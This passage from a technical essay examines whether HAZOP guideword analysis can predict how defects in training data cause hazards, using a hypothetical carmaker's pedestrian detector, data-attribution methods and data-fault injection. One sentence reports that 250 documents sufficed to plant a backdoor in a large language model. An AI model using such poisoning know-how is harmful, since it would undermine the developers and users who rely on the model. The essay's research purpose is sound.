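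Some of the defects were not recognisable as defects. Developers trained models to detect eye disease on clean images, and the models failed in use when images had specks of dust on them. A HAZOP team would have found nothing wrong with the training images unless its statement of intent had mentioned dust. In another project, a model predicted where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed the predictions, and the developers then discovered that most past attacks were missing from the data. If patrols had concentrated on the predicted places, poachers could have moved elsewhere, so part of the harm would have come from how people reacted to the model.

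These percentages show how many practitioners recalled a cascade, not how often a data defect causes harm. Defects that did no harm would rarely come up in the interviews. Sambasivan and colleagues also recruited partly through personal contacts, and nobody retrained a model to check whether the suspected cause was the real one. The study is better evidence that practitioners find it hard to diagnose failures than that any particular defect leads to a particular hazard.

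### Toxic text that made a model less toxic

A later stage of training can reverse the effect of a defect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with about a billion weights on a large collection of cleaned web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, to some of the training sets. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the toxic share in steps from 0% to 25%, with two seeds at each step.

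They then tried several common ways to make the finished models less toxic. Prompting adds an instruction to be respectful. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity as it writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of the two sets of test prompts.

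| Later treatment | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text | Effect of the toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | −3.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | −17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |

The toxic text made the untreated model worse but every treated model better. The small difference after supervised fine-tuning could be chance, since each setting had two seeds, but the pattern was the same on the other set of prompts. If the effects of toxic text and weak steering were additive, the score with both would be about 44 instead of 16.

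Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for a useful concept, a push of 10 units against toxicity also shifts the useful concept by 8. With an overlap of 0.2, the shift is only 2, so developers can push harder without spoiling the text. In a tiny network with 12 concepts in four dimensions, the overlap for a rare concept fell as the researchers added more examples of it. Toxicity was also slightly easier to detect with simple classifiers inside the language model trained with 25% toxic text than inside the one trained on clean text.

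The benefit has limits. When the toxic share rose above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Harm therefore does not rise or fall steadily with the size of this defect. Strong steering gave the model trained on toxic text a very low toxicity score, but it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering had almost no such effect. The 10% figure may not apply to a much larger model, and the researchers advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

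A HAZOP team would file the forum posts under the guide word "as well as" and list "model produces toxic text" as the consequence. That would be correct for anyone who uses the model without steering it, but wrong for a company that steers it before release. The team that selects the training text may not know which will happen.

### Retraining without the suspect examples

Perhaps tracing works better than prediction. Suppose the carmaker's vehicle hits a person in a dark coat, and investigators recover the camera image that the detector classified as background. They want to know which training images were responsible. In its simplest form, the question is whether the detector would have made the same error if the carmaker had trained it without those images. In the notation used for the premises, the effect of a group of images R is

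h(D, c) − h(D without R, c)

Researchers call the attempt to answer such questions data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that an exact answer requires retraining the model. Testing every image individually would take 200,000 training runs, and there are far too many possible groups of images to test.

An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. Give each training example a weight w, where 1 means that it counts fully and 0 means that it is absent. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the detector's loss on the collision image. Calculus gives the slope of f as one example's weight changes slightly, and the estimate extends that slope all the way to zero:

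f(without R) ≈ f(all examples) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples i in R

The formula treats the effect of a group as the sum of its members' effects, so separability is built in. The model that consists of one number, the mean of 100 readings, shows how much this matters. The slope for a reading 10 above the mean is 10/100, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the mean by 0.1. The true figure is 0.101. If 50 of the readings are each 10 above the mean, the formula predicts that removing all 50 will lower the mean by 5, but it falls by 10, because each remaining reading has more weight in the mean as others are removed.

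Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same kind of underestimate in real data. They used logistic regression, a simple method whose convex loss has no separate valleys where training could end up. They built groups of similar examples that contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, removed each group, retrained, and compared the result with the estimate. The estimates were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also constructed cases in which the ranking fails, so the good rankings on these datasets do not guarantee good rankings elsewhere.

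They then applied the method to data from different sources. In a set of medical texts labelled by automatic rules, a rule's influence depended on how many examples it labelled, not on how accurate it was. In a language dataset written by paid workers, a worker's influence did not correlate with how many examples they contributed. An engineer ranking sources by either size or accuracy would have needed a different rule for each dataset.

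Deep networks are not convex, and influence estimates for them have often been unreliable. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks, often wrong in deep ones, and highly imprecise for networks trained on ImageNet. Because the cause was unclear, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined both the experiments and the procedures for checking such estimates.

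### 300,000 small networks

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took a more laborious approach. They picked a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, trained a small network on them, and recorded how strongly it favoured the right class for one particular test image. They repeated this with 300,000 random halves. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the result from a list of the training images used:

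prediction = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the training images i that were used

Each θ is the estimated contribution of one training image to that test image. The same 300,000 networks can be used for every test image, but each test image needs its own set of θ values.

Ilyas and colleagues checked the formula by removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images and retraining. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a satellite image dataset. This is the best evidence for separability in any of the experiments, because the formula only adds up the contributions of individual images. But it only covers removing up to 2.6% of the data, and they don't expect a linear formula to work for every possible group.

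They also used it to find the training images on which a prediction depends. For about half the test images, removing a specific 0.4% or less of the training set made the networks wrong on average. Mislabelling took even fewer images. For half the test set, mislabelling 35 training images chosen for a given test image could change its prediction. The prediction for a particular image may therefore depend on a few dozen correct labels, even though networks can tolerate thousands of random wrong ones.

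Training time depends heavily on the model. The researchers could train 40,000 of their small networks, which need 17 seconds each, in a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. At that speed, the 110,780 runs for the carmaker's pairs would take about three days, but a full-sized detector takes far longer to train.

### Attribution for one fixed training run

Datamodels predict the average result over many training runs, but an investigator wants to explain the specific detector that was in the car. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates two sources of error in such an explanation. A better method can reduce the gap between its estimate and the average result, but not the variation between runs with different seeds, which doesn't come from the data. *MAGIC* removes that variation by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples, then estimates what this exact run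 would have produced with different data.

They then work backwards through the recorded training run, one step at a time, to calculate exactly how the final result responds to each example's weight. To test the method, they removed a random 1% of the data, repeated the same run and compared the results.

| Method | Tested on | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier approximation | Small image network, random 1% removed | 0.25 |
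| MAGIC | Same network, random 1% removed | 0.96 |
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning of a language model with 2 billion weights, random 1% removed | 0.97 |

The earlier methods did no better than guessing on the language model. The new estimates were also close in size to the true losses, unlike the earlier ones.

The method became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because it still extrapolates linearly from the original dataset. They removed examples at random, but an investigator would usually suspect a group of similar images, and Koh's group saw large errors in that case. Analyzing each test example also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. That is practical for a single collision, but thousands of possible scenes would require a very large amount of compute.

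Training must also be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no method that adds up the effects of single examples can be accurate for them. Developers can often modify the procedure to make it smooth. One simple way is to treat the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point, but the analysis then ignores the data used in those steps.

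### Explaining a failure and predicting one

With these methods, the carmaker's investigators could rank all 200,000 images by their effect on how the detector handled the collision image, provided the company had kept the seed, the order of the images and the code, and its training was smooth enough. They could then remove the top few hundred, repeat the training run, and see whether the detector still missed the person.

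This would identify images, but the worksheet lists deviations. The top few hundred images might all have loose boxes and come from the same recording car. To find out which property mattered, the investigators would have to correct one, leave the other unchanged, and retrain.

It is harder to trace an error to missing images, because there is nothing in the dataset to remove. Three of the seven guidewords, "no", "less" and "part of", describe this kind of deviation. If the investigators had spare night images, they could estimate how much adding them would have helped. Without any, they could only observe that few training images resemble the collision image, which suggests a gap in the data but doesn't prove that the gap caused the error.

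The result also depends on the rest of the dataset. In the table of missed pedestrians, loose boxes account for 11 points when night images are scarce and one point when they aren't. An investigator who blamed the boxes would be right about the detector in the car. But the carmaker might then spend a year redrawing boxes for its next dataset, which already has enough night images, and gain almost nothing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that most influenced a language model in the past need not be the best ones to train on next, and that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain.

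Controlled experiments on whole datasets come closer to what a worksheet needs. The benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the text at a time, a form of data-fault injection. But changing one property at a time would also have missed the interaction between night images and loose boxes.

All these methods need inputs that a HAZOP team doesn't have when it fills in the consequence column. Influence functions need a trained model and a particular output to explain. Datamodels can predict the results of new training runs, but only runs on subsets of images that the developers already have, and only for test images chosen in advance. When the carmaker's team writes its worksheet, it hasn't collected the images and doesn't know in which scenes the detector will fail.

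## What a guideword analysis of data can still claim

Before it has a detector to examine, the carmaker's team has to decide which images to collect, how carefully to check them and which tests to run. A worksheet could help the team find deviations, predict their consequences and rank them. The evidence against the clean mapping undermines some of these uses much more than others.

### Finding, predicting and ranking

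The experiments reveal little about the search for deviations. Researchers who inject a defect already know what it is, so their results can't show whether guidewords help people notice it. Most of the defects they studied fit some guideword, as long as the team picks a suitable parameter, but this doesn't prove that a HAZOP finds more than the same people would find without guidewords. A guideword analysis can still support the modest claim that guidewords take a team through a dataset systematically, and that the team can check much of what it finds by counting.

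A team can still make limited predictions from a guideword analysis. It can often name a plausible weakness, and the harm often shares some feature with the defect, such as its setting or format. But the team usually can't tell from the dataset whether the weakness will appear, how strong it will be, or what else will appear with it. Each entry in the consequence column is therefore a hypothesis, and some deserve more confidence than others. For example, several kinds of networks have learned shortcuts from an easy feature that matched the label almost perfectly, so a team that finds such a feature has good reason to act before training.

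A guideword analysis is weakest at ranking defects by severity. Teams tend to rank them by the amount of bad data or by how wrong the data look, and both can mislead. Networks learned to read digits when 89% of the labels were wrong, while 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. A scale based on the share of bad data would wrongly rate the label errors as several hundred thousand times more severe than the backdoor documents. Teams need measurements to rank severity, and until they have them they would do better to leave the severity column blank.

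### Guidewords first or hazards first

Defenders of the method can argue that it takes little time. If a team spends five minutes on each of 210 deviations, it needs 17.5 hours, or about two and a half working days. Deviations found at this stage are also cheap to correct, because the carmaker can send its recording cars out in the evening instead of commissioning a second round a year later.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of model safety arguments for autonomous systems, consider HAZOP, fault trees and STPA all applicable to machine learning. They also list objections a reviewer could raise against any such analysis: causes are difficult to identify, the likelihood of failure is hard to quantify, and completeness is hard to justify. Their suggested remedies include simulation, specialists in the type of model, and worst-case assumptions where necessary. Worst-case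 assumptions don't help much with ranking, because under them every row of the carmaker's worksheet ends with a pedestrian's death.

The alternative is to start from the hazards. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends that engineers consider the entire system before the AI component. Its reasons resemble the case against the clean mapping. According to Adelard, engineers can't feasibly predict how changing the training data will alter a model's behaviour, except in the simplest models.

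For the carmaker, this approach begins with the two hazards the detector can cause, which are failing to brake for a person and braking when nobody is there. The team then lists the situations in which the first could happen. Three levels of light, four kinds of place, three degrees of visibility and three kinds of road user make 108 situations. With 200 test images for each, the team needs 21,600 images. The advantage is that these tests can expose a failure whether the fault lies in the labels, the random seed or the network design, so the team doesn't need the coverage premise to find the problem.

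But the tests come after the carmaker has paid for its data, and the team can't tell from a failure on unlit roads what to change. The list of situations also depends on what people think of. A team that lists only situations with pedestrians will not test empty crossings, where a detector that relies on stripes gives false alarms. And no list of 108 situations comes close to covering the uses of a language model that answers any question.

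The two approaches suit different jobs, so they compete less than their supporters suggest. Adelard itself keeps guidewords such as "more" and "less" for data flows and components, and calls for research into new guidewords based on known AI failures. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) suggests that engineers may do better to take their classes of deviation from model testing, field testing and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. For example, if the carmaker's tests show that the detector misses people under umbrellas, the team can add "pedestrians, part of: nobody with an umbrella" to the worksheet for its next dataset. A sensible division of labour is to choose tests based on the hazards and use the guidewords to choose what to look for in the data. Experiments are then needed to link defects in the data to the hazards.

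### Guidewords for relations

Checking one property at a time would not reveal several of the most harmful defects. For example, every label was correct and every background was a real street, but certain labels appeared with certain backgrounds too often. A team can find such defects with the ordinary guidewords if it applies them to the relation between two properties.

| Relation | Guideword | Deviation | How to check |
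|---|---|---|---|
| Label and background | More | Pedestrians and stripes occur together more often than in the city | Compare the share of pedestrians in images with and without stripes |
| Label and time of day | Part of | Hardly any night images show a pedestrian | Count every combination of label and time of day |
| Label and annotator | Other than | One contractor marks wheelchair users as background | Give several contractors the same images |
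| Request and answer | Other than | The answer contains a security hole that the user didn't ask for | Read each answer together with its request |
| Training data and test data | As well as | Both contain frames from the same drive | Compare the places and times of recording |

The time-of-day check would have caught the dataset that met every written requirement but was still dangerous. Pedestrians appeared in 69% of its day images and 5% of its night images.

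Abbaspour and colleagues, writing about driving datasets, describe the last relation in the table as a common problem, for instance when developers divide consecutive video frames between training and test data. They cite a study of two public datasets in which the same places appeared in both the training and test data. Scores for models that draw maps from sensor data dropped significantly once the researchers kept the places separate. This defect makes developers overestimate the model rather than making the model worse, which also matters to anyone who relies on tests.

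Analysing relations between parameters adds 525 cells, because six parameters form 15 pairs and each pair is examined with seven guidewords at five stages of data preparation. The team could start with the five pairs that include the label, since a classifier learns whatever predicts the label. That would add 175 cells, which still nearly doubles the length of the study.

Counting also works only for properties that somebody has recorded. To look for others, the team could cover the person in each pedestrian image with a grey rectangle, cover a similar area in each background image, and train a small network to predict the label from what remains. If the network does much better than guessing, the team would have to check that it isn't recognising the rectangles by their size or position, and then find out what in the surroundings reveals the label.

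### The three rows rewritten

The revised worksheet lists several possible insufficiencies, or weaknesses of the trained model, for each deviation, where the original listed one consequence. The team fills in its first part before training. Entries a1 and a2 cover pedestrians randomly marked as background, b1 and b2 cover the shortage of night images, and c1 and c2 cover the crossing stripes in nearly every pedestrian image.

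| Entry | Possible insufficiency | Condition under which it appears | Affected subgroup | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Detector needs stronger evidence before it reports a person | Labelling errors go only from "pedestrian" to "background" | People half hidden by vans or poles | Images sorted by how much of the person is visible |
| a2 | Detector recognises people with too little confidence | Vehicle brakes only above a high confidence | All pedestrians, even those in full view | Share of people in full view who score below the braking limit |
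| b1 | Detector can't separate dark clothes from a dark background | Roads are unlit; loose boxes make it worse | People in dark clothes | Night images sorted by clothing and street lighting |
| b2 | Detector treats darkness as evidence against a pedestrian | Most of the night images show background | All pedestrians at night | Daytime images of pedestrians, artificially darkened |
| c1 | Detector relies on stripes and misses people without them | Background images rarely show stripes | People at kerbs and between parked cars | Pedestrians with no stripes in view |
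| c2 | Detector relies on stripes and reports people who aren't there | Background images rarely show stripes | People in the car and in the car behind | Empty crossings |

The condition column is there because most of these weaknesses depend on something besides the deviation. For example, the labelling errors endanger people in full view only if the engineers choose a high braking limit. Another department may make that decision, and the team can use the column to see whom to ask.

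The team fills in the second part after training detectors with and without each deviation. The figures here are invented to show what a completed sheet might look like. The assumptions are that annotators mislabel 10% of pedestrians, night images make up 5% of the data instead of 30%, and stripes match the label in 95% of images.

| Entry | Failures measured | Clean data | With the deviation (range over five seeds) | Model and training version |
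|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Half-hidden people missed | 8% | 11% (10–12%) | Detector 3.1, data version 12 |
| a2 | People in full view below the braking limit of 60% | 3% | 4% (3–5%) | Detector 3.1, data version 12 |
| b1 | People in dark clothes missed on unlit roads | 6% | 14% (11–17%) | Detector 3.1, data version 12 |
| b2 | Darkened pedestrians missed | 5% | 12% (4–23%) | Detector 3.0, data version 11 |
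| c1 | People without stripes missed | 4% | 31% (24–39%) | Detector 3.1, data version 12 |
| c2 | False alarms at empty crossings | 1% | 22% (15–28%) | Detector 3.1, data version 12 |

The range matters as much as the average. For the darkened pedestrians, one detector did slightly better than the clean average and another missed nearly a quarter of them. The team can't predict which kind the next training run will produce, so it has to test the detector it plans to install. That entry also comes from an older detector and an older version of the data, so the team should treat it as a hypothesis again until somebody repeats the test.

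An entry can become invalid without any retraining. If the engineers raise the braking limit from 60% to 90%, the result for people in full view no longer holds.

### Severity from the worst-affected group

On the revised sheet, severity is the largest increase in failures that the deviation causes in any one group. In the invented results, the stripes rank first at 27 percentage points and the random labelling errors rank last at three. Either an average over the whole test set or the share of bad images could hide this difference. That share is zero for the stripes because every image is correct.

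Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to the definition used in healthcare and repeated in draft guidance on machine learning in medical devices from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025). A team might therefore multiply each increase in failures by how often the vehicle meets the group concerned. Suppose that wheelchair users account for 0.2% of encounters with pedestrians and half-hidden people for 20%. A defect that makes the detector miss an additional 60% of wheelchair users adds 0.12 failures per 100 encounters, while one that makes it miss an additional 3% of half-hidden people adds 0.6.

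Multiplying failure rate by frequency puts the half-hidden people first and gives a correct count of failures. But like an average, it gives rare groups little weight, so a carmaker could use it to justify a vehicle that doesn't brake for most people in wheelchairs. It seems better to set a maximum failure rate that applies to every group, and to use frequency only to decide the order of repairs among defects within that limit.

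The miss rate measured for the worst group tends to be too high, because chance alone makes some groups look worse than others. If a detector misses 5% of people in each of 20 groups, and the test set has 100 images per group, the worst group will typically show a miss rate of about 9%. The team can avoid this by using half of the test images to identify the worst group and the other half to measure its miss rate. The team also needs enough images of that group, because with 200 images and a measured miss rate of 10%, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 6% and 14%.

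### Injecting a defect on purpose

The results column depends on data-fault injection. A usable procedure for the carmaker would look like this:

1. **Write down the prediction.** The team chooses a deviation and records the insufficiency, the subgroup and the test before anyone trains a detector. Otherwise it could search through the results afterwards and find some group that happened to do badly.
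2. **Prepare a reference dataset.** This is the cleanest version of the data that the team can get. It will still contain defects that nobody knows about, so every result is relative to this version.
3. **Inject the defect at several doses.** For the labels, these might be 2%, 10% and 20% of the pedestrians. For the stripes, they should lie close together near the top, perhaps at 85%, 95% and 99% agreement with the label, because harm from a shortcut can rise steeply there.
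4. **Retrain with several seeds at each dose**, and with the same number of seeds on the reference data.
5. **Compare the detectors on the stress tests**, group by group, including groups that the prediction didn't mention.
6. **Record the result** with the model, the data version and the training settings.

The third step is hard to do without changing other properties of the dataset. To cut the night images from 30% to 10% and keep the total constant, the team has to replace 40,000 of them with day images. If it only removed them, the dataset would shrink to 160,000 images, and a worse detector might be due to the smaller dataset instead of the missing night images. The team would also have to keep the share of pedestrians the same by day and by night, or it would create a relation between darkness and the label that it didn't mean to test.

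The comparison has to allow for σ, the standard deviation from seed to seed. If the team trains n detectors on each version of the data, the difference between the two averages has to exceed roughly

2.77σ / √n

before the seeds alone are an unlikely explanation. With five detectors on each side, this is 1.24σ, or nearer 1.5σ if the team has to estimate σ from the same ten detectors. If σ is two percentage points, five seeds are enough to detect a rise in misses of about three points, but a rise of one point would probably go unnoticed. For a danger that appears in only one training run in five, the team would still need 14 seeds.

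Injection can't measure the effect of leaving out a group that the team has never photographed. To test what happens when wheelchair users are missing from the data, for example, the team needs images of them to remove and more to test with. An injected defect may also be simpler than a real one. A program that flips labels at random doesn't reproduce the mistakes of an annotator who skips people behind vans because the instructions were unclear. It would be more realistic to audit a few thousand labels and inject mistakes that follow the same pattern as the real ones.

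### The price of 1,050 training runs

To test all 210 deviations at a single dose with five seeds, the team would need

210 × 1 × 5 = 1,050 runs

and five more on the reference data. If each run occupies a machine for a day, 20 machines would need about seven and a half weeks. Three doses would raise the total to 3,150 runs, and 14 seeds at a single dose would raise it to 2,940. This covers single defects only, since testing every pair would take centuries of machine time.

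A large company could afford 1,050 runs once, but probably not for every new detector. Even if all 210 deviations were harmless, a test with a one-in-20 false alarm rate would flag about ten of them as harmful, and more if the team checked many groups for each deviation. The team should therefore repeat the runs for any deviation that seems harmful before spending money on a remedy.

Testing a shortlist would be more practical. Twelve deviations at three doses with five seeds need 180 runs, or nine days on the same 20 machines. The team could choose the deviations it has found in its data, plus those that would be hard to correct later. The experts' predictions can reasonably guide this choice, because a wrong guess wastes some machine time but doesn't close a row.

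Small proxy models would reduce computing time much more. A machine with eight graphics processors could finish 1,050 runs in about 40 minutes at the speed of the small image networks in the datamodels study. But a defect that harms a small network may not harm a large one, and past results are not encouraging. Studies of label noise disagree about whether larger networks tolerate it better. Training on insecure code affected larger language models more in one set of experiments, so a team that tested only small ones might have declared the data safe. A small network may also be unable to detect a subtle feature that a large one would use as a shortcut.

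The team could check its proxy before trusting it by running perhaps ten deviations on both the small and the full-sized detector and seeing whether the two rank them similarly. If they do, the team can use the small detector to choose which of the remaining deviations to test in full. But a good result on the small detector still wouldn't show that a deviation is harmless, because agreement on ten deviations is weak evidence of agreement on any other. The same caution applies to a carmaker that buys a pretrained model and injects defects only into its own street scenes, since the supplier's data may contain defects the carmaker can't vary.

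### Failure modes, fault trees, STPA and bow-ties

Other methods, such as fault trees, FMEA and STPA, might work better where the premises fail. Many companies also use bow-tie analysis, which puts one hazardous event in the middle of a diagram, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Engineers then draw a barrier on each path. Barriers on the left should prevent the event, and those on the right should limit the damage.

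| Method | Defects that interact | Size of the defect | Different results after retraining | Hazards without a data defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Usually examines one failure at a time | Scores each failure but has no column for dose | Has no natural place for them | Finds them only if the list of items goes beyond the data |
| Fault tree | Can show them with AND gates, once someone knows about them | Treats a defect as present or absent | Can include a bad training run as a branch with a probability | Can include them if someone names the cause |
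| STPA | Looks for them directly | Describes scenarios without doses | Can include them if the diagram covers retraining | Finds them more readily, because a hazard needs no failed part |
| Bow-tie | Usually draws each cause as a separate path | Doesn't show it | Barriers on the right still apply | Barriers on the right still apply |

STPA deals best with interactions and with hazards that have no defect behind them. The bow-tie deals with them through barriers that work even if no one traces the hazard to its cause. Suppose the central event is that the detector reports "background" when a person is in the vehicle's path. A radar that stops the vehicle works equally well whether the cause was a wrong label, a missing night image or an unlucky seed.

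This argument requires a barrier that doesn't fail for the same reason as the detector. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* notes that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so a second camera network trained on the same images would be a poor choice.

The table has no column for locality because all four methods require somebody to say which people the defect will harm, and the diagram doesn't help them find out. A team that switches from HAZOP to one of these methods still has to guess or measure what the defect does to the model.

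### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

Carmakers have a further reason to keep some form of analysis. In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) as a Publicly Available Specification, which it can issue faster than a full international standard. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the specification recommends a safety analysis when developers write a dataset's requirements, when they design the dataset, and when they build it. Problems found in these analyses should lead to new requirements. The specification also names properties that a dataset should have, including completeness, representativeness and independence between training and test data.

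Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, emphasise that traceability has to run in both directions between each safety requirement for the AI system and particular dataset requirements. They add that developers have to approve a modified AI system again before returning it to use. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. They start from the hazard, a car that wrongly identifies its road as a motorway, and work down a tree of causes to show how an undetected learning problem could contribute.

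A link between two requirements is much easier to establish than a link between a defect and a hazard. The 2025 paper by Abbaspour and colleagues shows this unintentionally. In one of its examples, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated, so a dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated. In another, no more than 70% of a pedestrian may be hidden, so an image at 70.0% passes and one at 70.1% fails. These checks are clear and repeatable, but they can't show that 10,000 images are enough or that 70% is the right limit. Abbaspour and colleagues say that catching the unannotated images prevents the trained model from getting worse, but their example doesn't include a trained model. To justify the 70% limit, a team would have to train detectors with different limits and compare how well they detect partly hidden people.

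The specification also calls for causes. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, went through it clause by clause and found a chain of causes much like the one Burton had proposed. They read the clauses on safety analysis as requiring evidence about the effects of interventions, though they acknowledge that other readings are possible. On their reading, a worksheet of expert predictions would not be enough, but the results of data-fault injection would at least be the right kind of evidence.

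Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA may miss interactions between failures. They also say that spurious correlations can cause unpredictable errors, which limits how well anyone can forecast performance from the training data or by reviewing the model, and that retraining can unpredictably affect properties that developers have already verified. They propose combining all four methods they discuss. This may well find more deviations, but it doesn't make the effects of spurious correlations or retraining more predictable, because none of the four methods includes a training run.

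### Predictions that nobody has checked

The most direct test of a guideword study would be to compare its predictions with the finished model's failures. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for training data (the closest work measures something else), though one may have gone unnoticed or stayed inside a company.

*SAFARI* (2026) tests how well language models can help analyse the hazards of a car whose powertrain delivers force that the driver didn't ask for. It uses material from real industrial projects, but it treats experts' judgements as the correct answers, so a language model could agree with the experts on every case and share all their mistakes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies try STPA on a small scale, record the cost, and judge the benefit by the number and severity of new loss scenarios. This would show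 whether the method gives people new ideas, but a scenario would count as a success even if it never happened. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which argues for hazard analysis in machine learning, observes that outside traditional safety-critical fields, most studies only discuss how it might be applied.

Priyadershi and colleagues altered 1,996 recorded clips in seven ways, for example by adding fog or changing the brightness, and measured how a driving model's planned path changed. Comparing altered and unaltered clips showed an effect for all seven alterations, but a causal diagram they fitted to the results connected only three of them to the change in path. When they tried to identify the cause from the model's behaviour, they were right about 30% of the time, no better than always naming the most common answer. Because they altered the inputs to an already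 trained model, the results apply only indirectly to training data. Still, they suggest that a team will learn more by introducing a known fault and observing its effect than by trying to diagnose an unknown one.

A proper test of the worksheet would be fairly easy to design. One team would analyse a dataset with guidewords and another would analyse it without them. Both would seal their predictions before training, and a third group that had seen neither list would then look for failures in several trained models. Each list would be scored on the share of its predictions that came true and the share of the failures that it had predicted. The predictions would have to name a subgroup and a test, because "lower accuracy" comes true for almost any model. A carmaker that has kept its old worksheets and test reports could already try a rough version by checking whether its detectors turned out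 to have the hazards listed in the consequence column.
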